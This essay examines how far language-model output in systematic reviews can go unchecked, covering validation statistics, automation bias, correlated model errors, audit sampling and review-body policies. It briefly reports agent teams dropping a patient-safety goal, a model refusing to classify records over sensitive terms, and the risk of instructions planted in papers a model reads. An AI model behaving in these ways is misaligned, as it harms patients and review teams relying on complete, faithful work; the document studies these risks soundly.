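CESAR's rule for screening is clear but lenient in small samples. Suppose a tool finds 18 of 20 eligible studies. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The tool continues because the estimate is above 80% and the upper limit is above 95%, even though it may be missing about 30% of eligible studies.

A tool whose true sensitivity is 85% would find at least 18 of 20 studies about 40% of the time. With more data, the interval narrows and the rule becomes stricter, but it still asks only whether the tool might reach 95%. To show that a tool is reliable, the whole interval has to be above 95%:

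| Eligible studies found | 95% confidence interval | CESAR's rule | Shown to exceed 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64.0% to 94.8% | Drop | No |
| 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | Continue | No |
| 276 of 300 | 88.4% to 94.6% | Drop | No |
| 285 of 300 | 91.9% to 97.0% | Continue | No |
| 294 of 300 | 95.7% to 99.1% | Continue | Yes |

Gartlehner calls the 95% figure a "non-inferiority margin" in the slides, which could mislead readers who know the term from drug trials. In those trials, a treatment passes only if the least favourable end of the interval is good enough. CESAR compares the most favourable end with a fixed number based on expectations, rather than with the human team's result. This is a reasonable way to avoid dropping promising tools too early. Gartlehner describes the analysis as exploratory and descriptive, so the study isn't meant to prove reliability.

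CESAR is probably also too small to do so. The 12 Cochrane reviews in the otto-SR study originally included 64 studies, about five each. Fifteen reviews of that size would have about 80 eligible studies, and if each review used only one of the two tools, each tool would be tested on about 40. Finding all 40 would show only that a tool's sensitivity was above about 93%, even without allowing for clustering. Each tool could have more than 40 for abstract screening if the team counts every record that deserves a full-text reading. It could also have fewer, because updates often add only a few new trials.

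### What a confirmatory test would require

A confirmatory test would start by registering one claim about one task and a named model version before anyone runs the model. It should select reviews at random, or include every eligible review that starts within a set period, so that difficult topics are as likely to be included as easy ones. CESAR instead uses a convenience sample of reviews, probably from teams willing to take part, who may be more skilled with AI than most.

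To pass, the model would have to meet the threshold at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. For unchecked screening, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity might have to exceed 95%, and the model might also have to be non-inferior to two human screeners. The 95% threshold is needed as well because a poor model could be non-inferior to a weak human team. The analysis would allow for clustering. It would also report sensitivity for each review, because an average of 97% can include a review in which the model missed half the trials.

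By the earlier calculation, a 3-point non-inferiority margin requires about 400 eligible studies. At five per review, that means 80 reviews, more than five times as many as CESAR plans to include. The required number falls if the model and the people tend to miss the same studies, and rises if misses cluster within reviews. One group could hardly pay for this alone, but a platform like CESAR could keep adding reviews for several years under a common protocol and use the human results as the control for every tool. Researchers would have to analyse each model version separately, or show that a new version performs like the old one before combining results from the two.

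The test would also need a minimum sensitivity, based on the harm that missed trials do to a review's findings. Researchers could take completed reviews with adjudicated data, remove 1%, 3% or 5% of the trials, and count how often the conclusion or its certainty rating changes. They should remove small trials and those with null results more often than others, since models seem to miss these most. A guideline panel could then decide how often it would tolerate a changed conclusion and calculate the sensitivity needed to stay within that limit. The required sensitivity might differ between a review of five trials and a review of fifty.

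## Checking the output without rereading everything

A model that has passed a test can still fail on the next review, because the topic, criteria and papers are all new. A team that lets the model work unattended needs a way to notice its mistakes, and methods that take less effort reveal fewer kinds of them.

Suppose a model screens 10,000 records, keeps 300 and excludes 9,700. It keeps 97 of the 100 eligible records, so three of the exclusions are wrong. The table shows five ways to look for those three, assuming a person takes 0.9 minutes to read each abstract.

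| Check | Human reading time | Wrong exclusions it can find |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads every exclusion | 146 hours | Any that the person recognises |
| A person reads 700 that the model marked as doubtful | 10.5 hours | Only those the model doubted |
| A second model rescreens everything | Only the disagreements | Only those the second model gets right |
| A program tests fixed rules, such as publication dates | None | Only those that break a rule |
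| A person reads a random 300 | 4.5 hours | Very few, but the sample helps to estimate the total |

### When a person reads everything

A reviewer who rereads everything may still miss errors, because people tend to accept an answer that a machine has already given. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

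Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested it on a task much like data extraction. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was right. The researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
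| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke one of the written rules | 31% |

Taking a number from the wrong year is like taking a trial result from the wrong time point, and the written rules, such as counting only whole-company totals, are like a protocol's instruction to use only intention-to-treat results. Checkers also reject correct values. One table's figure was correct, but recognizing this required some knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

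Trained reviewers should do better than online workers, but the two clinicians who checked TRoB-1's risk-of-bias ratings each corrected fewer than half of its errors. Errors were unusually common in Beck's experiment, where four of the last seven tables contained an error. Someone who has confirmed 50 correct values in a row may check the next less carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

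Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong figures, which might have put people on their guard. When workers had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, which may matter when choosing a checker.

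A system that makes people stop at a checkpoint can't easily make them read what they are approving. CoSLR, a review system built at Tampere University, requires a person to approve the search, select the papers and validate the final report. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, September 2026) reports a user study in which 63 people, mostly software-engineering students and researchers, used CoSLR for about 15 minutes and then rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

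These ratings measure attitudes after a short trial. Nobody completed a review, and the study didn't record whether anyone skipped a check. Still, a third of users were ready to trust unchecked output so soon, which is a reason to worry about checkpoints that users can pass with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do the most harm, for example by making the user open the cited source before approving a claim.

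Reviewers can also avoid automation bias by answering before they see the model's output. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a recent systematic review, two reviewers extracted the data independently, then compared their work with output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends something similar for screening, after models flagged human mistakes that could have excluded eligible studies. Answering first should make a review more accurate, but it saves no human time.

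### Whether a person improves on the model

Even a careful checker may not improve on the model's result. The broadest evidence comes from AutoAnalysis, the automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI clearly outperformed people alone. But in the 54 experiments (171 effect sizes) that also measured AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The difference was *g* = −0.35, about a third of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. A pair can fall short when the person overrules the model's correct answers or abandons their own correct ones.

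AutoAnalysis slightly exaggerates the loss because it always compares the pair with whichever of the person and the model scored higher alone. If all three were equally good and each result were an average over 50 cases, chance differences between the two solo results would make the pair look about 0.08 standard deviations worse on average. That is too little to explain the reported −0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20, and the same researchers' conventional meta-analysis from 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI, found −0.23. So although the automated pipeline's own audits were small, the pipeline probably didn't produce the loss.

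The average does imply that a team can't assume a checker helps. To find out, the team has to score the model's output before and after the check, but many evaluations report only the result after it. Studies of medical diagnosis give similar reasons for caution. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and AI together weren't clearly better than AI alone. It also cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

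But the average doesn't justify removing the checker from a review. The person was sometimes the better of the two, and a team that hasn't measured both doesn't know which to rely on. Results also varied widely between experiments (I² = 93.8%), so the average is a poor prediction for any one task. It also covers speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Even a check that slightly lowers average performance could be worthwhile if it catches the rare error that would reverse a conclusion.

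Results also depend on how a team combines the two sets of answers. In screening, a team can avoid choosing between the person's judgement and the model's by keeping every record that either one includes. Adding a second opinion under that rule can't lower sensitivity, and in the eye-gaze review it raised sensitivity from about 83% to 97%. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

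### A second model as the checker

Having a second model check the output costs far less than having a person do it. The usual advice is to choose a model from a different company, in the hope that models with different training will make different mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose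 the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In screening there are only two answers, so two models that are both wrong about a record always agree. The value of their agreement therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same records. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

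If two models each miss a share *p* of eligible records, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same record with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 5% and ρ = 0.56, the pair misses 2.9% of eligible studies, so its sensitivity is 97.1%. That is better than one model's 95%, but it is less than half the gain in the earlier example, where independent errors gave 99.75%. By the same formula, the two runs of GPT-5.4 in the eye-gaze review had an error correlation of about 0.68. The tasks are too different to compare that figure closely with 0.56, and nobody seems to have published the error correlation between current models from different companies on screening.

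Adding models helps less than adding independent judges would. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues divide the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. The same correction is used for studies clustered within a review. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of about 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were worth 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did no better than its best member.

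Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured error consistency, a kappa-style statistic, at 0.78 between a Qwen and a Gemma model but 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Using such models as screeners would leave people with many more records to read.

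Shared errors also inflate a model's score when another model grades it. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they counted shared mistakes as correct answers. A second model can find errors worth fixing, but how often it agrees with the first doesn't measure the first model's accuracy.

### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether teams of agents, which many automated review systems use, look after the whole result as well as a single agent does. The study used only Claude models on software and consulting tasks, so its findings are at most suggestive for evidence synthesis.

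In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the test measured which goal the agents gave up. A team of nine Claude Mythos Preview agents built a program that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's program. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team was only 3 points worse on safety than the single agent.

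Agents in the sepsis teams ran the finished program on real data less often than a single agent did, and they were less likely to fix harmful results when they saw them. Each tended to stay within its own part of the job. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the coordinator write down what safe performance meant.

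A review pipeline has similar gaps between its parts. The extraction agent may use the screening results without checking them, and the writing agent may do the same with the extracted numbers. It seems sensible to make one agent responsible for tracing each main result back to its source paper, but someone would have to test that on reviews.

### Sending disagreements to a person

A compromise is to accept the answers several models agree on and have people decide the rest. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tried this with GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all several generations old. The three models agreed on 2,049 of 2,499 records and excluded two of the 237 relevant records in that group. The procedure needed 1,458 human decisions instead of 5,028.

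That is a very good result, with some reservations. A single reviewer supplied the reference answer for most of the records, and the team had revised the prompt 22 times using the other 471. The approach did worse on one of the four older datasets that Hilkenmeier and colleagues reanalysed. Of the eligible records in that dataset on which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama agreed, the models excluded 15%, and no person would have seen those records again.

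Hilkenmeier and colleagues recommend trying the models on a labelled sample first and stopping if F1 is below 0.9 or Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, is below 0.8. The dataset with the 15% loss would have passed this check, with scores of 0.92 and 0.89. Another dataset scored 0.78 and 0.62 and would have failed, even though unanimous exclusions lost no eligible records. Both measures count wrongly kept records as well as lost ones, so a stopping rule for screening needs a separate limit on lost studies.

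Disagreement between people and models can also reveal a badly worded question. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a 21-item checklist for studies that track how groups of people change over time. They compared the answers with expert ratings of 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. One item was whether a study reported the number of cases per class for all the statistical models tested. The language models often answered yes after finding the numbers for only some of the statistical models, while the experts required them for all.

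The team split that item in two, clarified others and removed four. Agreement among the five models and the human rater (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Some of the gain must come from removing hard items rather than from clearer wording. Using disagreement to revise the questions is still worthwhile, because one rewritten question can prevent the same mistake in every later study.

Models can agree on a wrong answer, as they did on one of the removed items. The item required plots of every statistical model, and the language models matched the human rating only about 10% of the time. At that accuracy, five models average half a right answer per study, so in at least half of the studies none of them was right. Because the only possible answers were yes and no, all five gave the same wrong answer in those studies. A rule that sends only disagreements between models to a person would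 have accepted all of those answers.

Using better models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took cases that one automated judge had got wrong with high confidence and gave them to three larger language models. In 82 of 83 cases, the panel's median answer was the same wrong answer the first judge had given. A few of the reference answers may themselves be mistaken, since models would also agree with each other if the reference were wrong. Either way, reviewers who read only the cases where models disagree or confidence is low won't see these.

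### What programs can check

Programs don't make the same misreadings as a language model, so they are useful for checking its output wherever the check can be written as a rule. Besides the range checks and RoB 2 flowcharts described earlier, a program can compare extracted numbers with other results in the same paper.

For the earlier trial with 100 people in each arm, a model entered the standard error of 1 as the standard deviation. With the correct standard deviation of 10, the 2-point difference has a *p*-value of 0.16; with the wrong one, the *p*-value is far below 0.001. If the paper reports 0.16, a program can compare it with the *p*-value calculated from the model's entry and flag the mismatch.

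It can also check that every trial on the inclusion list appears in the extraction table, and that the record counts add up from one stage to the next. These checks would catch a trial lost between two agents, but they can't show that a trial should have been on the list.

### What a random sample can show

The checks so far are for finding individual errors. Reviewers can use an audit sample to estimate how many errors remain, including those that every model makes with confidence. The sample has to be random, and the auditor shouldn't know what the model decided. Someone who knows that all the records are rejections will expect to find nothing relevant, so it helps to mix in some records that the model kept.

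In the example, three of the 9,700 excluded records were eligible. A random sample of 300 covers about 3% of the exclusions, so an audit of that size has roughly a 91% chance (0.969³) of including none of the three.

An audit that finds no errors in 300 excluded records is weak evidence that the model missed few eligible ones. By the zero-error rule from the previous section, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, which is 97 missed records. The model kept 97 eligible records, so missing another 97 would make its sensitivity only 50%. Its actual sensitivity is 97%, but this audit can't distinguish that from 50%.

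To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, the team has to rule out six or more missed records. That would take a sample of about 3,800 records with no missed ones among them, or 57 hours of reading. The audit would usually fail, because a sample that large has a 78% chance of containing at least one of the three missed records.

Random audits work much better when errors are common. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen values in an extraction table are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, with a confidence interval from roughly 3% to 8%. Because errors cluster within papers, checking a few values from many papers is better than checking every value from a few.

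### Sampling the doubtful records more heavily

For screening, a team can concentrate the audit on exclusions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model marked 700 of its 9,700 exclusions as doubtful, and those 700 include two of the three eligible records. If the team still reads 300 records but takes 210 from the doubtful group and 90 from the other 9,000, the chance of finding at least one eligible record rises from 9% to 51%.

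The team must then weight each error by the number of records it represents. They read 30% of the doubtful records, so an eligible record found there represents 1/0.30, or 3.3, records. One found among the others would represent 100. If the audit finds only one eligible record, and it is in the doubtful group, the estimate is about three missed records. Treating the 300 records as an ordinary random sample would give an estimate of 32.

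Weighted sampling is a good way to find errors, but it gives less information about the confident exclusions, so it is a poor way to show that none remain. Finding no errors in only 90 of these exclusions is compatible with an error rate of 3.3%, or about 300 missed records among the 9,000. If the models share a confident mistake, it will be in this group.

The team can also test the model on studies already known to be eligible, from earlier reviews or from experts. If the model is given 59 such studies and keeps them all, its sensitivity on similar studies is probably above 95%. But well-known studies may be easier to recognise than obscure ones, so the test could overestimate the model's sensitivity across the whole review.

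### Correcting a total

A checked sample can also correct a total without a full reread. Suppose a model judges the risk of bias in 1,000 trials and rates 400 of them, or 40%, as high risk. Experts then rate a random sample of 200 without seeing the model's answers. In that sample, the model rated 24 trials as high risk that the experts did not, and missed eight that the experts rated high. The model therefore overcounted by a net 16 trials in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 32%.

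Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In symbols, the estimate is

(average model rating over all trials) + (average of expert rating − model rating over the checked trials),

where a high-risk rating counts as 1 and any other as 0. The model's ratings can be badly biased and the estimate will still be right on average, as long as the checked trials are a random sample and the experts' ratings are the right standard.

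The estimate's uncertainty comes from the correction, because the 40% is a count of all 1,000 ratings. The difference between expert and model is −1 for 24 trials, +1 for eight and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 32/200 − 0.08², or 0.154. The standard error is √(0.154/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 37%, or slightly narrower if the calculation accounts for the experts having read a fifth of the trials.

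The experts' 200 ratings alone would also give 32%, but with an interval from about 26% to 38%. Adding the model's 1,000 ratings narrows the interval about as much as 83 more expert ratings would.

A less accurate model can make the estimate worse. Suppose it wrongly rated 44 of the 200 trials high and missed 28 that were high. The net excess is still 8 points, but the interval widens to between 24% and 40%, and the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the model. Comparing the intervals with and without the model takes a minute once the sample exists.

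The correction also applies only to the total. It doesn't identify which of the 400 high-risk ratings are wrong, so it can't fix a meta-analysis that excludes high-risk trials. It is useful for questions such as how many trials in a field have a serious flaw.

### When to audit again

An audit describes one model, with one prompt, on one kind of paper. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors again on trusted examples whenever the judges or the task change. For a review, that means repeating the audit when the model is updated, the prompt or criteria change, or records come from a new source, such as conference abstracts after years of journal articles.

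An old correction can make the estimate less accurate if the model has changed. Suppose an update improves the risk-of-bias model, and it now rates 34% of the trials as high risk, 2 points too many. A team that still subtracts 8 points would report 26% instead of the correct 32%.

An update to a model can also change which records it processes. In Hilkenmeier's study, Gemini Pro 1.0 refused to classify 15 records, apparently because they contained terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking". If a company tightened its content filter between two updates of a review on child abuse, the model could start skipping studies the review needs.

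The easiest first step after an update is to run the new version on the records that people have already checked and count the decisions that changed. This can reveal a large shift within an hour. A new error estimate requires people to check a fresh random sample of the new version's decisions, because the team may have tuned its prompt on the earlier records.

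## Deciding which judgements to leave to a model

An audit can estimate how often a model is wrong, but a review team still has to decide whether that error rate is low enough to stop checking the output. Review organisations and the agencies that assess new drugs have begun to set rules for this decision.

### What RAISE recommends

The RAISE guidance began with an online survey that drew 164 responses. According to Thomas and Hair, its authors posted a first version in September 2024 and later expanded it to three papers. The third paper, on selecting and using tools, sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces from the 2026 version:

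| Category | How a team may use the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Directly, if the team acknowledges and allows for limitations and biases |
| Human verification required | After a person has checked it, which usually means reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | If the team has tested the tool in this review and found it adequate, for example comparable to people |
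| Exploratory and supplementary use | As a starting point that people rework extensively, or in addition to the established method |
| Not acceptable for use | Not at all |

Cochrane also reproduces the recommendations for protocols and searches. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, two of RAISE's authors, gives the category for several other tasks. For the remaining tasks, the table below follows Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. Nested Knowledge sells one of the two tools in Cochrane's CESAR study, so it has an interest in reading the recommendations generously, but it agrees with Flemyng and Lenkewitz on screening, extraction and risk of bias.

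| Task given to a language model | RAISE recommendation |
|---|---|
| Formulating the question or drafting the protocol | Human verification |
| Exploring the literature with a search agent | Acceptable, but not for formal retrieval of studies |
| Translating a search query | Human verification |
| Screening | Validation within the review |
| Data extraction | Validation within the review |
| Judging risk of bias | Validation within the review, as a supplement to human judgement |
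| Combining results across studies | Not acceptable |
| Interpreting or summarising results across studies | Not recommended |

The ban on combining results applies to a language model that does the synthesis itself. Reviewers may pool results with ordinary statistical software, and a model may write the code if a reviewer knows enough to check it. Tools that apply GRADE are still in development.

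Validation within the review is the most important category for unchecked use, because a team whose model passes may then use its output without reading all of it. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) presents validation and human verification as alternatives, and every tool based on a language model currently needs one or the other.

Validation is difficult in an ordinary review. Suppose the paracetamol team tests a model on its own 12 eligible trials and the model finds them all. That shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model's sensitivity is above 78%. If the team instead tested the model on the 100 abstracts that deserved a full-text reading and it kept every one, the same calculation would put its sensitivity above 97%. But the team knows which 100 those are only if people have already screened all the records, which leaves no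 screening for the model to do. Validation saves work when a review is large enough for people to label one part and leave the rest to the model, or when the team will keep updating the review for years.

The example of "comparable to human performance" also does not specify which humans to compare the model with. Judging by the results of Gartlehner's randomised trial, a model with 90% sensitivity would pass if compared with a single screener but fail if compared with a pair. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as good enough. CESAR's minimum sensitivity for data extraction rose from 90% in Gartlehner's April slides to 92% in Flemyng's June article. Farhad Shokraneh, who studies review methods at Oxford and Bristol, told The New Republic that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it", which is still true of its thresholds.

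Flemyng's more concrete list of reasons to reject a tool includes performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, no way to audit the output, and a developer who doesn't answer questions. The first would count against otto-SR, since its published results come from the team that built it.

### Responsibility and oversight

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a policy shared by Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, from a study's eligibility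 to the certainty of the evidence.

All four organisations require human oversight, but they don't say how much a person has to read. Flemyng describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use AI, which a team can support with published evidence and validation. The Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) tell authors not to automate any step fully and to have a person verify all AI output. By Flemyng's account, then, a validated model could reject abstracts that nobody has read in a full systematic review, but it could not do so in a rapid review, even though rapid reviews otherwise allow more shortcuts. The rapid-review statement predates the 2026 RAISE categories, which may explain the mismatch.

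Health technology assessment agencies advise health services on which drugs and devices to pay for. England's agency, NICE, sets out its rules for companies in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*. Companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and only to augment human involvement, with "a capable and informed human in the loop". NICE asks them to discuss their plans with it, declare what they used and present validation results. They remain accountable for everything they submit. NICE also lists ways AI might help with systematic reviews, but states in *How this position statement was developed* that the list isn't an endorsement.

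Canada's Drug Agency (2025) adopted all of NICE's positions with minor changes, such as extra points on ethics. In July 2026 it published guidance on a related task, extracting variables from unstructured health data. According to Smart & Biggar's *Canada's Drug Agency guidance document on use of AI methods*, the agency thinks AI should not yet replace well-established methods where those can give reliable results.

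These positions may change. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, includes whole systematic reviews by agents "trusted to perform without human intervention" among the future possibilities for NICE's research lab. In the United States, the National Academies are updating their standards for systematic reviews and heard from RAISE's authors in April 2026, according to the speaker notes for *Finding What Works in Health Care* (National Academies, 2026). An AI developer's slides on the National Academies website label a review run entirely without human oversight "not currently allowed".

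### The case for less checking

Reviews take an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, and then go out of date. The median gap between updates of a Cochrane review was 57.2 months, according to an analysis cited in *5 Best AI Tools for Evidence Synthesis in 2026 (Free + Paid)*, an article by Paperguide, which sells such a tool. In the meantime, doctors may be treating patients based on old evidence.

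Suppose a new treatment prevents one death in every 200 patients, and 10,000 patients a month would receive it if a review supported it. Each month of delay would then result in 50 preventable deaths, so six months of human checks would result in 300. Suppose also that skipping the checks would add 5 percentage points to the chance of wrongly finding no benefit, and that this mistake would stand for five years. The mistake would result in 3,000 preventable deaths, so adding 5 points to its probability adds 150 expected deaths. With these numbers, the checks do more harm than good unless they reduce the risk of that mistake by at least 10 points.

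People also make many of the errors that checking is supposed to prevent. Gartlehner and colleagues, who oppose full automation, note that up to 50% of the data elements people extract contain errors, depending on experience and topic. For AI tools, they cite error rates of 4% to 31%, with a median of 14%. These figures come from different studies and can't be used to rank people against models, but they make it hard to treat human work as the safe default. For some questions, nobody has the staff for a careful review, and the realistic alternative to unchecked model output is a single hurried reader or no review.

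Checking accounts for little of the 67 weeks, though, which weakens the argument from delay. By the earlier estimate, two people would need a total of about 105 hours to screen and extract everything in the paracetamol review, which is less than two weeks of full-time work for the pair. In the example, a two-week delay would lead to about 25 deaths, and the checks would prevent 150. The balance changes again for very large reviews, because a single reader would need 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, to read the abstracts of 100,000 records.

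### The case against

An error rate means little unless people agree on the right answers. They mostly agree on the number of patients in a trial, and often on eligibility, but even experienced raters often disagree about risk of bias. A team can't show whether a model makes few or many errors on such a task, so it has no measurement to justify leaving the output unchecked.

Authors may also be unable to explain a decision they are responsible for. Suppose a guideline panel asks why the paracetamol review left out the largest trial. A reviewer who read the paper might answer that half the patients had sciatica, and the panel can dispute that. If nobody read it, the authors can only pass on the reason the model generated, or rerun the model, which might produce a different decision. Gartlehner and colleagues write that AI tools can't be accountable for their errors, so authors must answer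 for reasoning that no person did.

Logging every decision and its reason, as AutoAnalysis does, helps a good deal because people can then examine any decision that someone questions. But a reader is unlikely to question the exclusion of a small trial they have never heard of.

Finally, errors in a review can spread to guidelines, and correcting the review doesn't automatically correct the guideline. Xu's team found human errors in published meta-analyses, but there seems to be no documented case of an unchecked model's error reaching a clinical guideline. That is only slightly reassuring, because current rules rarely allow guideline panels to use reviews that rely on unchecked models.

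Less checking is therefore easiest to justify when a model screens abstracts for very large reviews, where the work is long and teams can measure the model's errors. There is much less reason to reduce checking of judgements about risk of bias and certainty of evidence, which take far less time in most reviews and have no agreed answers to compare the model's with.

### Risks of deferring to a model

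If three teams independently review the same question and each has a 5% chance of missing a particular trial, the chance that all three miss it is about one in 8,000. If they all use one model that misreads the trial the same way each time, that chance rises to as much as one in 20. The average number of missed trials is the same, but comparing the reviews is less likely to reveal a mistake. Researchers have found that repeat runs of one model share many errors, as do models from different companies. The claim that one model's error could spread across many published reviews is so far supported only by argument.

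Companies can also change a hosted model without telling its users, and a living review could then apply different standards from one month to the next. Deliberately switching models had large effects on data extraction in the *MetaRigor* tests, but nobody appears to have shown that an unannounced change distorted a published review. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise teams to ask whether a tool's performance can change over time, and to check that the model version and prompts are recorded.

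Another risk is that a model treats a fraudulent or retracted trial as reliable. Human reviewers did this in 2021, when meta-analyses of ivermectin for Covid-19 included an Egyptian trial that a preprint server withdrew after critics found signs of fabricated data. For models, the risk is mostly inferred rather than measured, because the usual tests score only whether a model follows the criteria and copies the numbers correctly. A model that accurately extracts data from a fabricated trial is therefore scored as correct. A program can check the included trials against a list of retractions, but it can't find fraud that nobody has reported yet.

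NICE and Canada's Drug Agency also warn that someone could plant instructions for a model in the material it reads, though neither describes a case from a systematic review.

Reviewers' loss of skill is a slower problem. They learn to recognise a badly reported trial by reading hundreds of trial reports, and a team that stops reading them may eventually have nobody who can audit the model. This is plausible, but for evidence synthesis it has only been argued, not demonstrated. Testing it would require following reviewers for several years and measuring how many planted errors they catch.

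Gartlehner and colleagues also warn of a risk to the field as a whole. They predict a flood of automated reviews that look sound but lack critical judgement. If that happens, peer reviewers will have more reviews to examine and fewer visible signs of which ones are poor.

### The contrast with mathematics

In mathematics, AI agents already produce long pieces of work that people mostly don't read. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

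A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, makes this possible. If the checker works properly and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, however many false starts the agents made. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, in case the agents proved something slightly different from what was intended, but these are much shorter than the proof.

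In a review, the protocol plays the part of the theorem's statement. But no program can verify that a set of 12 trials is the right answer to it, because the criteria are in ordinary language and the evidence is in papers that may be incomplete or wrong. Programs can still check parts of each step:

| Step | What a program can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Search | That the query retrieves the eligible studies already known | That it retrieves the unknown ones |
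| Screening | Fixed rules, such as publication date | That a study fits the criteria |
| Data extraction | That a quotation is in the paper and the numbers are consistent | That a number belongs to the right outcome and time point |
| Risk of bias | That the ratings follow from the answers to the signalling questions | That the answers are right |
| Pooling | That the result follows from the data and the chosen method | That the studies belong together |
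| Certainty | That a confidence interval crosses a threshold | That the evidence applies to the patients in question |

Pooling is the only step in a review with something close to a proof checker, since anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same number. In the other steps, an answer that fails a program's check contains an error, but passing is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Better models will make fewer errors in these steps, but passing the check will still be weak evidence. A review team therefore has to know how reliable its model is, whereas mathematicians can trust a proof from an unreliable agent once a proof checker has verified it.

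### A decision procedure

A team can decide separately for each kind of judgement in the review by answering four questions before it sees any output:

1. Who will act on the result, and could an error in this step change what they do?
2. How would anyone discover the error, and could they correct it before it did harm?
3. Can a program verify the answer?
4. What is the model's measured error rate on similar papers, with the same version and prompt?

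If a program can fully verify the model's answers, nobody needs to read them. If an error couldn't change anyone's decision, or someone would find and correct it in time, the team can audit a random sample instead of reading every output.

In all other cases, the decision depends on the fourth question. The team should decide in advance the highest error rate it can tolerate, and leave the output unread only if the upper confidence limit of the measured rate is below that limit. If the team has no measurement, or experts don't agree on the right answers, a person should make the judgement first and then use the model as a second opinion.

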